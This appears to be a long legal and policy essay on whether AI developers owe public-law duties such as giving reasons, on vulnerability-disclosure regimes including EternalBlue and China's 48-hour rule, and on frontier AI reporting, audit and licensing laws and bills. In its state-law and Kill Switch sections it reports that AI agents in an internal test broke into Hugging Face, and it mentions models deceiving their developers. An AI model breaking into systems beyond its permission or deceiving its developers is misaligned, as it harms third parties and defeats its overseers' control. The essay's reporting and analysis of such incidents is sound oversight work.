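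An order to publish reasons is easier to challenge, because it forces the company to speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to tell one applicant privately which published criterion she failed would be much easier to defend, since the company would be stating a fact, not an opinion on a political controversy.

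### Britain

English courts look more at what a private body does than at where its power comes from. This approach comes largely from *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987). The Panel policed company takeovers under a code that the City of London's financial institutions had written. It had no legal powers of its own, but a firm that defied it could lose access to the stock market. The Court of Appeal held that judges could review the Panel's decisions because the government had chosen to rely on it instead of passing a law. The bidder that had complained still lost, because the court found nothing wrong with the Panel's decision.

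CEPA's description of Anthropic as "behaving like a regulator" sounds like an argument from *Datafin*. An English court would be unlikely to review a decision made in San Francisco, so suppose the developer's London subsidiary had turned the maintainer down. She could argue that the company controls who gets to protect essential software, and that the government would have to do the job if the company stopped.

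Later cases make this hard to win. In 1992 the Court of Appeal refused to review the Jockey Club's decision to disqualify the Aga Khan's filly from a race. The club controlled most of British racing, but the government had never made it part of any public system of regulation. In 2018 the same court refused to review the accountancy firm KPMG, which was checking the compensation Barclays offered customers under a scheme the bank had agreed with the financial regulator. KPMG's role was much closer to a public system of regulation than a developer's choice of customers is. The maintainer would have a better case if ministers announced that they were letting the companies decide who could access dangerous models, and backed those decisions with penalties.

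Success would not guarantee her reasons. English law imposes no general duty to give them, though judges often require them when fairness demands it.

The Human Rights Act 1998 gives a claimant a separate route. Section 6 applies the European Convention on Human Rights to public authorities, and to private bodies when they carry out "functions of a public nature". In *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), the city had placed an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease in a private care home and paid most of her fees. The company that owned the home wanted her to leave after a dispute with her family. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the company was running a business under contract, not performing a public function, so she could not rely on her Convention right to respect for her home.

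If a company that a city pays to house a frail woman is outside section 6, a developer that sells software is surely outside it too. Parliament reversed the result in *YL* the following year for people whom public authorities place in care homes, but it did not change the general test. The maintainer would also struggle to name a Convention right that the refusal violated.

### The European Union

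EU law has a doctrine that treats some bodies as part of the state, which could help the case for holding developers to public law, but its purpose is narrow. A directive instructs member states to change their laws. If a state misses the deadline, people can often enforce the directive against the state, but not against a private company. The Court of Justice therefore had to decide which bodies count as part of the state, or as an "emanation" of it.

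*Foster v British Gas* (1990) concerned women whom British Gas, then a nationalised company, had forced to retire earlier than men. The court held that they could rely on a directive in a claim against a body that provides a public service under the state's control and has special powers for that purpose. In *Farrell v Whitty* (2017) it explained that state control is not essential. A directive could also be relied on against a private association of motor insurers, because Ireland had given it the task of compensating the victims of uninsured drivers and a statute obliged every motor insurer to join and fund it.

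No government has given the developer such a task or such powers. Even if one had, the maintainer would need a directive that entitled her to the model or to reasons, and no directive does. The right to reasons in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies only to the Union's own administration. Competition law might help her more, since a dominant company must sometimes supply a product that others cannot do without. But she would have trouble proving that the developer is dominant or that its model is indispensable while rivals offer similar models.

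European legislators have been more willing than judges to impose public-law duties on private companies. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a user's post must explain why and let the user complain. In *Private Power, Public Values* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Lucas Henrique Muniz da Conceição attributes such laws to a European habit of treating concentrated corporate power as a constitutional problem, whereas Americans worry more about the government. The maintainer cannot use the Act because nobody has removed anything she posted, but it holds large private companies to two of the duties she wants.

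### Freeman's argument and the reply from liberty

Jody Freeman, an administrative lawyer at Harvard, thinks governments can do the same through their dealings with companies. In *Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization* (2003), she argues that privatisation can spread public values to companies, though critics usually fear that those values disappear when a company takes over a prison or a welfare office. Companies want public money and work, so the state can make them accept fair procedure, openness and equal treatment in return. She calls this "publicization", and relies more on contracts, budgets and regulation than on judges expanding the category of state actors.

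Her argument applies best where developers share work with the government. An agency that helps a developer vet applicants could insist on published criteria and a short explanation for each rejected applicant. The argument is much weaker when a developer sells an ordinary product to an ordinary customer, because the company is not doing public work.

The contract would also need to name the maintainer. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let clinics sue drug makers for breaking price agreements the companies had signed with the federal government. A contract's terms also depend on the values of the officials who write it. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its bargaining power to demand fewer limits on surveillance rather than more accountability.

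The main objection to extending public law is that the line between public and private protects freedom. In *Halleck*, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that a broader doctrine would restrict "individual liberty and private enterprise", since owners would have to open their property to everyone or to no one. Anthropic, for example, could refuse the Pentagon's terms and then accuse the government of violating its freedom of speech because it was a private company. If selling to the military had made it part of the state, its legal position would have been much weaker.

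A broad rule could also discourage useful cooperation. If a developer became a state actor whenever it told the NSA about a weakness in encryption, its lawyers would advise it to tell the NSA less.

These are good reasons for judges to keep the doctrine narrow, but they don't count against specific duties. New York's rules on free air time bound the nonprofit in *Halleck* although it was not a state actor, and the justices noted that it might be liable under state law for breaking them. A legislature can likewise require a developer to explain a refusal without subjecting the developer's other conduct to the Constitution. Whether such a duty is justified depends on the argument about legitimate power over strangers, which the state action doctrine does not settle.

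### The likely result

| Claim | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Public function (United States) | Fails | A new Supreme Court majority |
| Joint action (United States) | Open | Proof that officials took part in refusing her |
| Hearing and reasons under the Constitution | Fails, even against a state actor | A law or promise that entitled her to access |
| Common carrier, without a statute | Probably fails | An offer by the developer to serve everyone |
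| Judicial review (England) | Probably fails | A government decision to rely on developers as regulators |
| Human Rights Act (United Kingdom) | Fails | An Act like the one that followed *YL* |
| Emanation of the state (EU) | Fails | A public task with special powers, and a directive to enforce |

Even the open claim would do little more than let the maintainer challenge an official's improper motive. It would not let her make a developer that acted alone explain itself. Only a legislature could create a general right to reasons, a deadline for deciding applications, or an appeal to someone outside the company.

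Legislatures have required reasons for other private decisions. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to tell rejected applicants, on request, why they were refused credit. This did not make banks state actors, and they still decide who gets a loan. A rejected applicant can find out that the bank relied on a debt she has already paid and ask it to reconsider. The maintainer, by contrast, cannot tell whether the developer thinks she is a security risk or has confused her with somebody else.

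## How holders of dangerous knowledge have acted under public duties

A right to reasons would help the maintainer little if companies that have to give reasons behave no better than companies that don't. AI developers have hardly any such duties yet, so their conduct can't show whether the duties change behavior. But intelligence agencies, software makers and a chemical company have all held dangerous knowledge under some kind of legal duty, and enough documents have become public to judge how they behaved.

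### Congress and the inspectors general

Under the National Security Act, American intelligence agencies must keep the intelligence committees of Congress "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant planned activities. The Act does not require the committees' approval, so they cannot veto an operation. Committee members may not publicly disclose the secrets they hear.

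A duty to report to a secret court exposed the NSA's violation of limits on its searches of telephone records, but only after more than two years. From 2006 the court let the agency collect records of Americans' calls in bulk, on condition that it searched them only for numbers with a reasonably suspected link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department admitted to the court that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. The judge, Reggie Walton, then required the agency to get the court's approval for its searches.

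The congressional intelligence committees knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but they could not tell voters. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, an answer he later called "clearly erroneous". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not say why without revealing classified information. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked details of it to the press.

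Inspectors general work inside the executive branch but report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The inspector general for the whole intelligence community reported in 2023 that 80 per cent of the office's recommendations since fiscal year 2016 had been closed, which normally means that officials had acted on them. That suggests agencies act on the office's advice, though the figure does not show how important the recommendations were. Inspectors general are easier to remove than the law implies. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the required thirty days' notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

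### How the equities process handles a flaw

Suppose an NSA analyst finds an unknown flaw in a router that hospitals use. The equities charter of 2017 sets deadlines for most of what follows:

1. The NSA submits the flaw with its recommendation, and the secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
2. Those agencies have five business days to declare an interest and to agree or object. If they object, experts from both sides have another seven to settle the matter.
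3. If the experts fail, the interagency board decides, by majority vote if necessary, and a losing agency can appeal.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the NSA should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. Otherwise the board looks at the flaw again within a year, or sooner if officials learn that somebody is exploiting it.

The charter lists what officials should consider. The defensive factors are how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. Against these, officials weigh how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or law enforcement and whether agencies could get the same information another way. They also consider relations with industry and foreign governments. The charter assigns no weights to these factors. In Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day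 Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that officials can estimate the risk reliably, since even Microsoft often cannot tell how many medical devices or bank machines contain a piece of its code.

Some flaws never reach the board. An agency may have agreed to secrecy with the company that sold it the flaw or the foreign government that shared it. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside firm to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it had nothing to submit for review because it had not bought the technical details. *Auditing the Government’s Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), a law journal article, identifies the government's purchases of hacking tools as a particular source of risk. If an AI developer told the NSA about a flaw under a confidentiality agreement, the agency might also be able to keep that flaw out of the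 review.

Congress has written only one part of the process into law, the duty to report on it. Each year the intelligence committees should receive a classified report with the number of flaws that agencies submitted, excluded and disclosed, and the public should learn how many flaws the government disclosed and how many of those the makers patched. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new and ten were ones it had kept secret in earlier years. The number patched "is unknown", because the agencies do not collect it. When Wyden published the appendix in early 2025, it was the only one the public had seen, although the requirement goes back to 2018.

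Officials have long said they disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they review. If that was true in 2023, the 29 new disclosures mean the government kept only about three new flaws that year. But at that rate, the ten older flaws it released would have taken more than three years to accumulate. The board may have been clearing out an old stock, or it may keep a larger share than officials claim. Nobody outside can tell which, and a Wyden aide told Zero Day that even the classified reports contain too little for the committees to oversee the process properly.

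### EternalBlue

The best-documented failure to disclose involved EternalBlue, a tool that the NSA built around a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency used it for more than five years, former employees told the Washington Post in a story that the Daily Herald republished as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. Early versions tended to crash the computers they entered, so a senior supervisor had to approve each target. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw. One former employee, who compared the tool to "fishing with dynamite", said that if a target had turned it against the United States, the entire Defense Department would have been vulnerable. The NSA is part of that department, but the danger did not lead it to disclose the flaw.

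In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The Obama administration decided that the NSA should warn the affected companies, since the tools had by then lost much of their intelligence value. According to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, the exact date Microsoft heard about EternalBlue is not public, and the company would not confirm that the NSA was its source. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue a month later.

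On 12 May, criminals used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England, which had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June, Russian military hackers used the same flaw, among other methods, in an attack on Ukraine called NotPetya. It spread to companies around the world, and a former White House adviser put the damage at more than $10 billion.

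Sources disagree about whether an earlier warning would have prevented this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Blame NSA for WannaCry* argues that hospitals would have kept running old versions of Windows however much warning they had, and that the flaw would probably still have been exploitable years later. The auditors' report partly supports this, since it found that health officials had told hospitals to install the patch in March and April and that the affected ones had not done so. But most of the infected machines in the health service ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. The Conversation's *Should spies use secret software vulnerabilities* argues that five more years would have protected many more users. That seems right, if only because hospitals replace computers and every machine bought after an early fix would have come with it, although the attacks would still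 have hurt those who never update anything.

EternalBlue's lesson for the equities process is less clear, because the process hardly operated when the NSA began using the tool. The government wrote the first charter in 2010, but Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that until 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and only its own. The White House restarted the process in the spring of 2014. Officials have not said whether the board then considered EternalBlue. Either it did and left the flaw in place for more than two years, or the NSA, which wanted to use the flaw, alone decided whether to keep it secret.

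The NSA has acted differently since. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows 10 checks digital certificates. It also publicly took credit for the report, which it had not normally done. The 2017 charter may have contributed to this change, or the agency may have wanted to repair its reputation after WannaCry.

### What private researchers do with flaws

A security researcher who follows coordinated disclosure reports every flaw to the software's maker, including those most useful for spying. Nobody in that process weighs the flaw's value as a weapon. Between 2019 and 2021, Google's Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline, and the makers had fixed 351 (93 per cent) by early 2022. No law required Google to publish these figures, whereas American intelligence agencies are legally required to publish the equivalent figure but say they do not know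 it.

Google has its own reasons to do this well, since its customers use the software it tests. But coordinated disclosure is only a professional norm, and a researcher who prefers money can sell a flaw to a broker, who may resell it to a government. In 2019 one broker publicly offered up to $2.5 million for a way to break into Android phones. The norm therefore seems to work well among people who already want software fixed, but it gives users no protection against researchers who would rather sell what they find.

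AI has made the norm harder to follow. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand recounts reporting a flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learning that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Soon afterwards, a researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep another flaw secret for five days, but others who had found it independently published it within hours.

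These cases also weaken the argument for keeping flaws secret. RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that outsiders would discover only about 6 per cent of a typical stock of secret flaws within a year. At that rate, an agency could reasonably hope to be the only one using a flaw for a long time. If ten strangers can find the same flaw in six weeks, officials applying the charter's criteria should disclose much more than they used to. But Anand's example was an online shop, and flaws in hardened systems may still be harder to rediscover.

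### China's 48-hour rule

Since 1 September 2021, China has required software makers to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, as The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* explains. Makers usually have no patch by then. They must also fix their products, advise users, and immediately tell the supplier of any flawed component. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the two-day deadline as current law.

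*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and with the national computer emergency team, which runs a database meant for defenders. The partners with access to that database include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence agency), a military contractor connected to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem, and a university centre that does research on "attack and defense".

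This is good evidence that spies can see the reports, but doesn't show that they have used any particular one. Cary and Del Rosso also found that 151 companies supply the Ministry of State Security with at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. Those flaws come through a separate partnership scheme, so the count does not measure the effect of the 2021 rule.

Other evidence suggests that the ministries use what they receive. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that employees of the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon, in leaked chats, discussed a request to the police ministry for flaws that contestants had found at a hacking competition. Although those flaws came from a contest, the chats suggest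 that the police ministry was distributing such information.

Counts of attacks have been less helpful. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-day flaws and thought the new rule was the likely reason, but it had less than a year's data. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* then reported a fall, from twelve in 2023 to five in 2024, and suggested that China was saving its flaws for a crisis. These counts cannot test the theory if both a rise and a fall can support it. Recorded Future also found that Chinese researchers were disclosing fewer flaws to foreign makers and the public, which fits the theory better. But Cary and Del Rosso note that American sanctions had already reduced such reports from some Chinese firms.

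Alibaba's case shows more clearly how the rule changes a company's incentives. In November 2021, engineers at its cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging program used in a vast number of products, and told the American foundation that maintains it, as coordinated disclosure requires. The ministry heard about the flaw from others some two weeks later and suspended a partnership with the company for six months. The suspension gave other Chinese firms a reason to tell the ministry promptly, whatever else they did.

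### Europe's 24-hour rule

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has an even shorter deadline but covers far fewer flaws. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns someone is exploiting a flaw in its product has had 24 hours to send an early warning to a national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. If it does not do so in time, the emergency team can tell them instead. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

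While legislators were negotiating the Act, more than fifty security experts signed an open letter against this duty. They feared that dozens of government bodies would hold a running list of unpatched flaws, which intelligence services might use or thieves steal. The legislators kept the duty but let the emergency teams delay passing on details when wider circulation would be dangerous. The duty also covers only flaws already under attack, which reduces the risk because at least one attacker knows about them before any government does.

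The Act covers little of what matters for an AI developer. It applies to the developer's own products, so it would not oblige Anthropic to report a flaw that Claude finds in another company's browser. From December 2027 a manufacturer will have to tell the maintainer when it finds a flaw in a component it uses, but a developer searching other people's code for unexploited flaws will remain free to decide whom to tell. The reporting duty is three months old, so it is too early to tell whether companies obey it.

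### IBM and DuPont

In the 1970s, IBM had knowledge very similar to the encryption findings of December 2026. Its researchers were designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, which the American government adopted for civilian use in 1977. By 1974 they had discovered differential cryptanalysis. An attacker using this method encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, tracks how the difference affects the output, and works back towards the key. IBM strengthened its cipher against the method but kept the method secret from the public.

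Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, explained the silence twenty years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). IBM and the NSA had discussed the matter and concluded that publication would reduce America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. In 1978 the Senate intelligence committee investigated the NSA's role in the standard. It reported that the agency had not tampered with the design, though it had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough. The committee's public summary did not mention the secret method.

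Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli academics, rediscovered the method and published it around 1990. IBM's cipher withstood it well, but FEAL, which a Japanese telephone company had introduced in 1987, did not. IBM's silence had therefore not harmed its customers, but it had left people who relied on other ciphers exposed. IBM had no legal duty to those people, and the agency it consulted had good reason to want them exposed.

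Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency immediately if it learns that one of its chemicals may pose a substantial risk to health. DuPont was under this duty when it used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 its own tests showed that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby, and in 1984 it found the chemical in the tap water of nearby communities. It reported neither finding at the time.

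The agency learned of them in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents through a lawsuit for a farmer near the plant whose cattle were dying. In December 2005, DuPont agreed to pay a penalty of $10.25 million and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting that it had broken the law. The agency called this the largest administrative penalty it had won under an environmental statute, but the two sums together equaled about three days of DuPont's profits that year. Within weeks, the agency asked DuPont and seven other companies to stop using PFOA and similar chemicals by 2015, and all eight agreed.

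Other companies besides DuPont had also failed to report. In 1991 the agency offered to cap the penalties of companies that searched their files for reports they should already have sent. More than a hundred took part and handed over more than 10,000 documents. Many companies had apparently ignored the duty or read it very narrowly for well over a decade, and the agency had no way of knowing what was missing.

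### Who receives the warning

| Case | Who was entitled to hear | What use that body had for the secret | How long the people at risk waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | Other agencies, at least from 2014 | Several of them spy or investigate | More than five years |
| Log4j | China's industry ministry | Police and intelligence bodies can see its reports | About two weeks, because Alibaba told the maintainers |
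| Differential cryptanalysis | Nobody, though IBM consulted the NSA | Breaking foreign ciphers | About sixteen years |
| PFOA | The Environmental Protection Agency | None | About sixteen years |

IBM and DuPont stayed silent for about equally long, so a statutory duty did not by itself make DuPont disclose sooner. The cases differed in what officials did once they knew. The NSA could use IBM's discovery and helped keep it secret. The environmental agency had nothing to gain from keeping the chemical's dangers secret, and it sued DuPont and pressed the industry to stop using the chemical. China's rule similarly gives the state early knowledge of flaws, whether or not users ever benefit. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires manufacturers to warn users as well as officials.

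These are only a few cases, and the scandals among them are easier to find than the successes, because it usually isn't news when an agency quietly reports a flaw and the maker fixes it. A larger study gives some evidence that duties owed directly to the people at risk can change behaviour. In the late 1990s, American water utilities had to start sending their customers yearly reports on contamination. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared 517 suppliers in Massachusetts. They estimated that among the larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, violations fell by 30 to 44 per cent, and the most serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

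A developer cannot send every hospital a description of an unpatched flaw, because attackers would read it too. The nearest equivalent is a duty to warn the maker, who can write the fix, and to tell users once it is ready. If officials also need to know, the choice of agency matters. The government's new clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws, Gold Eagle, is voluntary and exists to get flaws fixed. But the Treasury and CISA run it with the Defense Department, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, and the NSA is part of that department. A developer that reports a flaw there must trust that the NSA's hackers will not use it before the maker releases a patch.

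Even the right recipient cannot demand a test result that it does not know exists. The environmental agency had this problem with DuPont, and it found out about the result only because a farmer sued and a court made the company open its files.

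## Laws and bills on reporting, auditing and licensing

In the 1980s, DuPont's scientists had test results that the Environmental Protection Agency had not seen. Lawmakers can deal with such secrets by requiring companies to report certain events, by sending inspectors, or by forbidding companies to use a product until an official approves it. For frontier AI, American states have relied mainly on reporting, while the European Union can also order a model off the market. The White House has asked developers to hire auditors, and several bills in Congress would make audits or licences compulsory.

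Nearly all of these rules apply to a model or an accident. They could therefore miss a discovery such as a weakness in somebody else's encryption, which a developer can make without releasing a model or having an accident.

The table starts with the instrument that gives officials the least power and ends with the one that would give them the most.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who inspects | Strongest order | Status in December 2026 |
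|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A company's signature | Auditors whom the company hires | None | Auditors due by 31 December |
| California and New York laws | A new model or a serious incident | Officials read reports but do not test models | A fine | California's in force, New York's from January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident outside testing | Homeland Security, from companies' reports | Shutdown | In committee |
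| EU AI Act | A model on the European market | The European Commission or its experts | Withdrawal from the market | Full powers since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | A company's computing power and spending | Private auditors and licensed assessors | Suspension, even of internal use | Under revision |
| MONITOR Act | A planned release | Independent organisations | Refusal of release | Newly proposed |
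| SAFE AI Act | Planned use, inside or outside the company | Government evaluators inside the company | Refusal of release, and limits on how fast models improve | Discussion draft |

### The accord and its auditors

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. It relies on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as reported in the Transformer newsletter's *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

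The deadline is for hiring an auditor, not for completing an audit, so a company could meet it by signing a contract on 30 December, before the auditor had examined any models. A company that missed the deadline would break no law, and no official could order a company to act on its auditor's findings. Falsely claiming to have an independent auditor would be riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has sued companies for breaking their published privacy promises and might sue over such a claim too.

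Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking Senate leaders for mandatory audits and government safety standards. They argue that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Requiring audits by law would not give auditors a way to judge whether a model is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a federal framework proposed by OpenAI on these grounds, because its audits and tests for severe risks depend on methods that do not yet exist. Auditors hired in December will have the same difficulty, but they can answer simpler questions, such as whether a company told software makers about flaws by its own deadlines. With access to Anthropic's records, an auditor could probably take just an afternoon to settle VulnCheck's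 complaint about ten overdue findings.

### State laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Covered companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the developer gets a hearing before it pays.

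California's law counts the theft of a model, or a developer's loss of control over one, as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would not count under those provisions. The law also covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe much more likely, but lawyers could disagree about whether those agents did so.

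SB 53 may help officials learn of test results they would not know to ask for, although it does not send inspectors. It protects employees who work on risks from dangerous capabilities if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer who thought her company was hiding such a danger could therefore report it, but this depends on her being willing to come forward.

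New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator, and repeat offenders can face penalties of $3 million. Illinois had also passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, by the time the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* surveyed the field this summer. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the three states' statutes "closely related".

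### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of models that could cause large-scale harm have the strictest duties. They must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could cause such harm.

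The Commission can demand documents from a company, test its model or appoint experts to test it, and order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can respond to the Commission's findings before the Commission decides on a fine, and can challenge that decision in the EU's courts.

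OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary code that sets out one way to comply. They promise to give the Commission a report on each model's risks at about the time they release the model in Europe. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms.

Americans who want stronger federal law can point out that these companies already accept such duties in Europe. But the EU AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is when developers made the discoveries that worried the NSA in December.

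### The Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is well short of the two-thirds they would need to override a veto, and Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. Bills not passed by 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

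Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require operators of the largest AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that operators would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, the department could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. Lieu's office says the bill would also preserve forensic records so that people can learn from failures.

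Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered it. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model in an internal test.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is broader. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. As introduced, the bill would require any company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary of commerce within 72 hours. A larger developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check that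 it had followed the framework. Failure to comply could cost $1 million a day.

The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would need an additional inspector licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would assess whether the company's precautions were good enough and send its reports to the department and the company at the same time.

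The annual audit is the more practical of these inspections, because an auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised. It is much harder to judge whether precautions are good enough. The bill accepts precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but nobody can measure either very precisely. Under this standard, a large enough benefit to customers could also justify a serious danger to a hospital that never used the model.

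Parts of the bill resemble the public-law duty to give reasons. A developer that significantly changed its safety framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days. A developer that redacted part of a report would have to explain what kind of information it had removed and why, and give officials the full text. If the bill had been law in February 2026, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause training, but it would have had to justify doing so. A developer releasing a model to a few partners in confidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, could delay its public report but would have to send it to the department immediately.

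The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, after finding an imminent risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. A developer that defied an order could face penalties of $10 million a day.

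Unlike the officials who shut down Anthropic's models in June, the secretary would have to state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it. The bill would also make such an order the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. But an official could still use export controls by giving another reason, such as espionage.

Trahan has been revising the bill, but Obernolte had not accepted her changes by the end of November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her revision would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties of the same kinds, while her version would override only weaker state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). It still contains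 no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three main frontier bills in Congress.

### Licences and embedded examiners

The other two main bills would let the government refuse a model before anything went wrong. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test it. Hashim and colleagues think this would, in effect, put the Trump administration's current practice into law. If VandeHei is right that officials already slow and reject models in secret, a statute would be an improvement, because American law normally lets a company challenge an agency's refusal in court unless Congress has ruled this out. The same rule would apply to decisions under the Kill Switch and SAFE bills.

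If a developer needs a licence only to release a model, it can still use the model privately without one. A company that never intended to sell a model could spend months using it to search the world's software for flaws.

The SAFE AI Act would close this gap. The discussion draft, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could limit how fast a company's models improved. Developers would be liable when their models harmed other people in ways nobody intended. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a separate bill with the same name that would create a testing process led by the government's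 standards institute.

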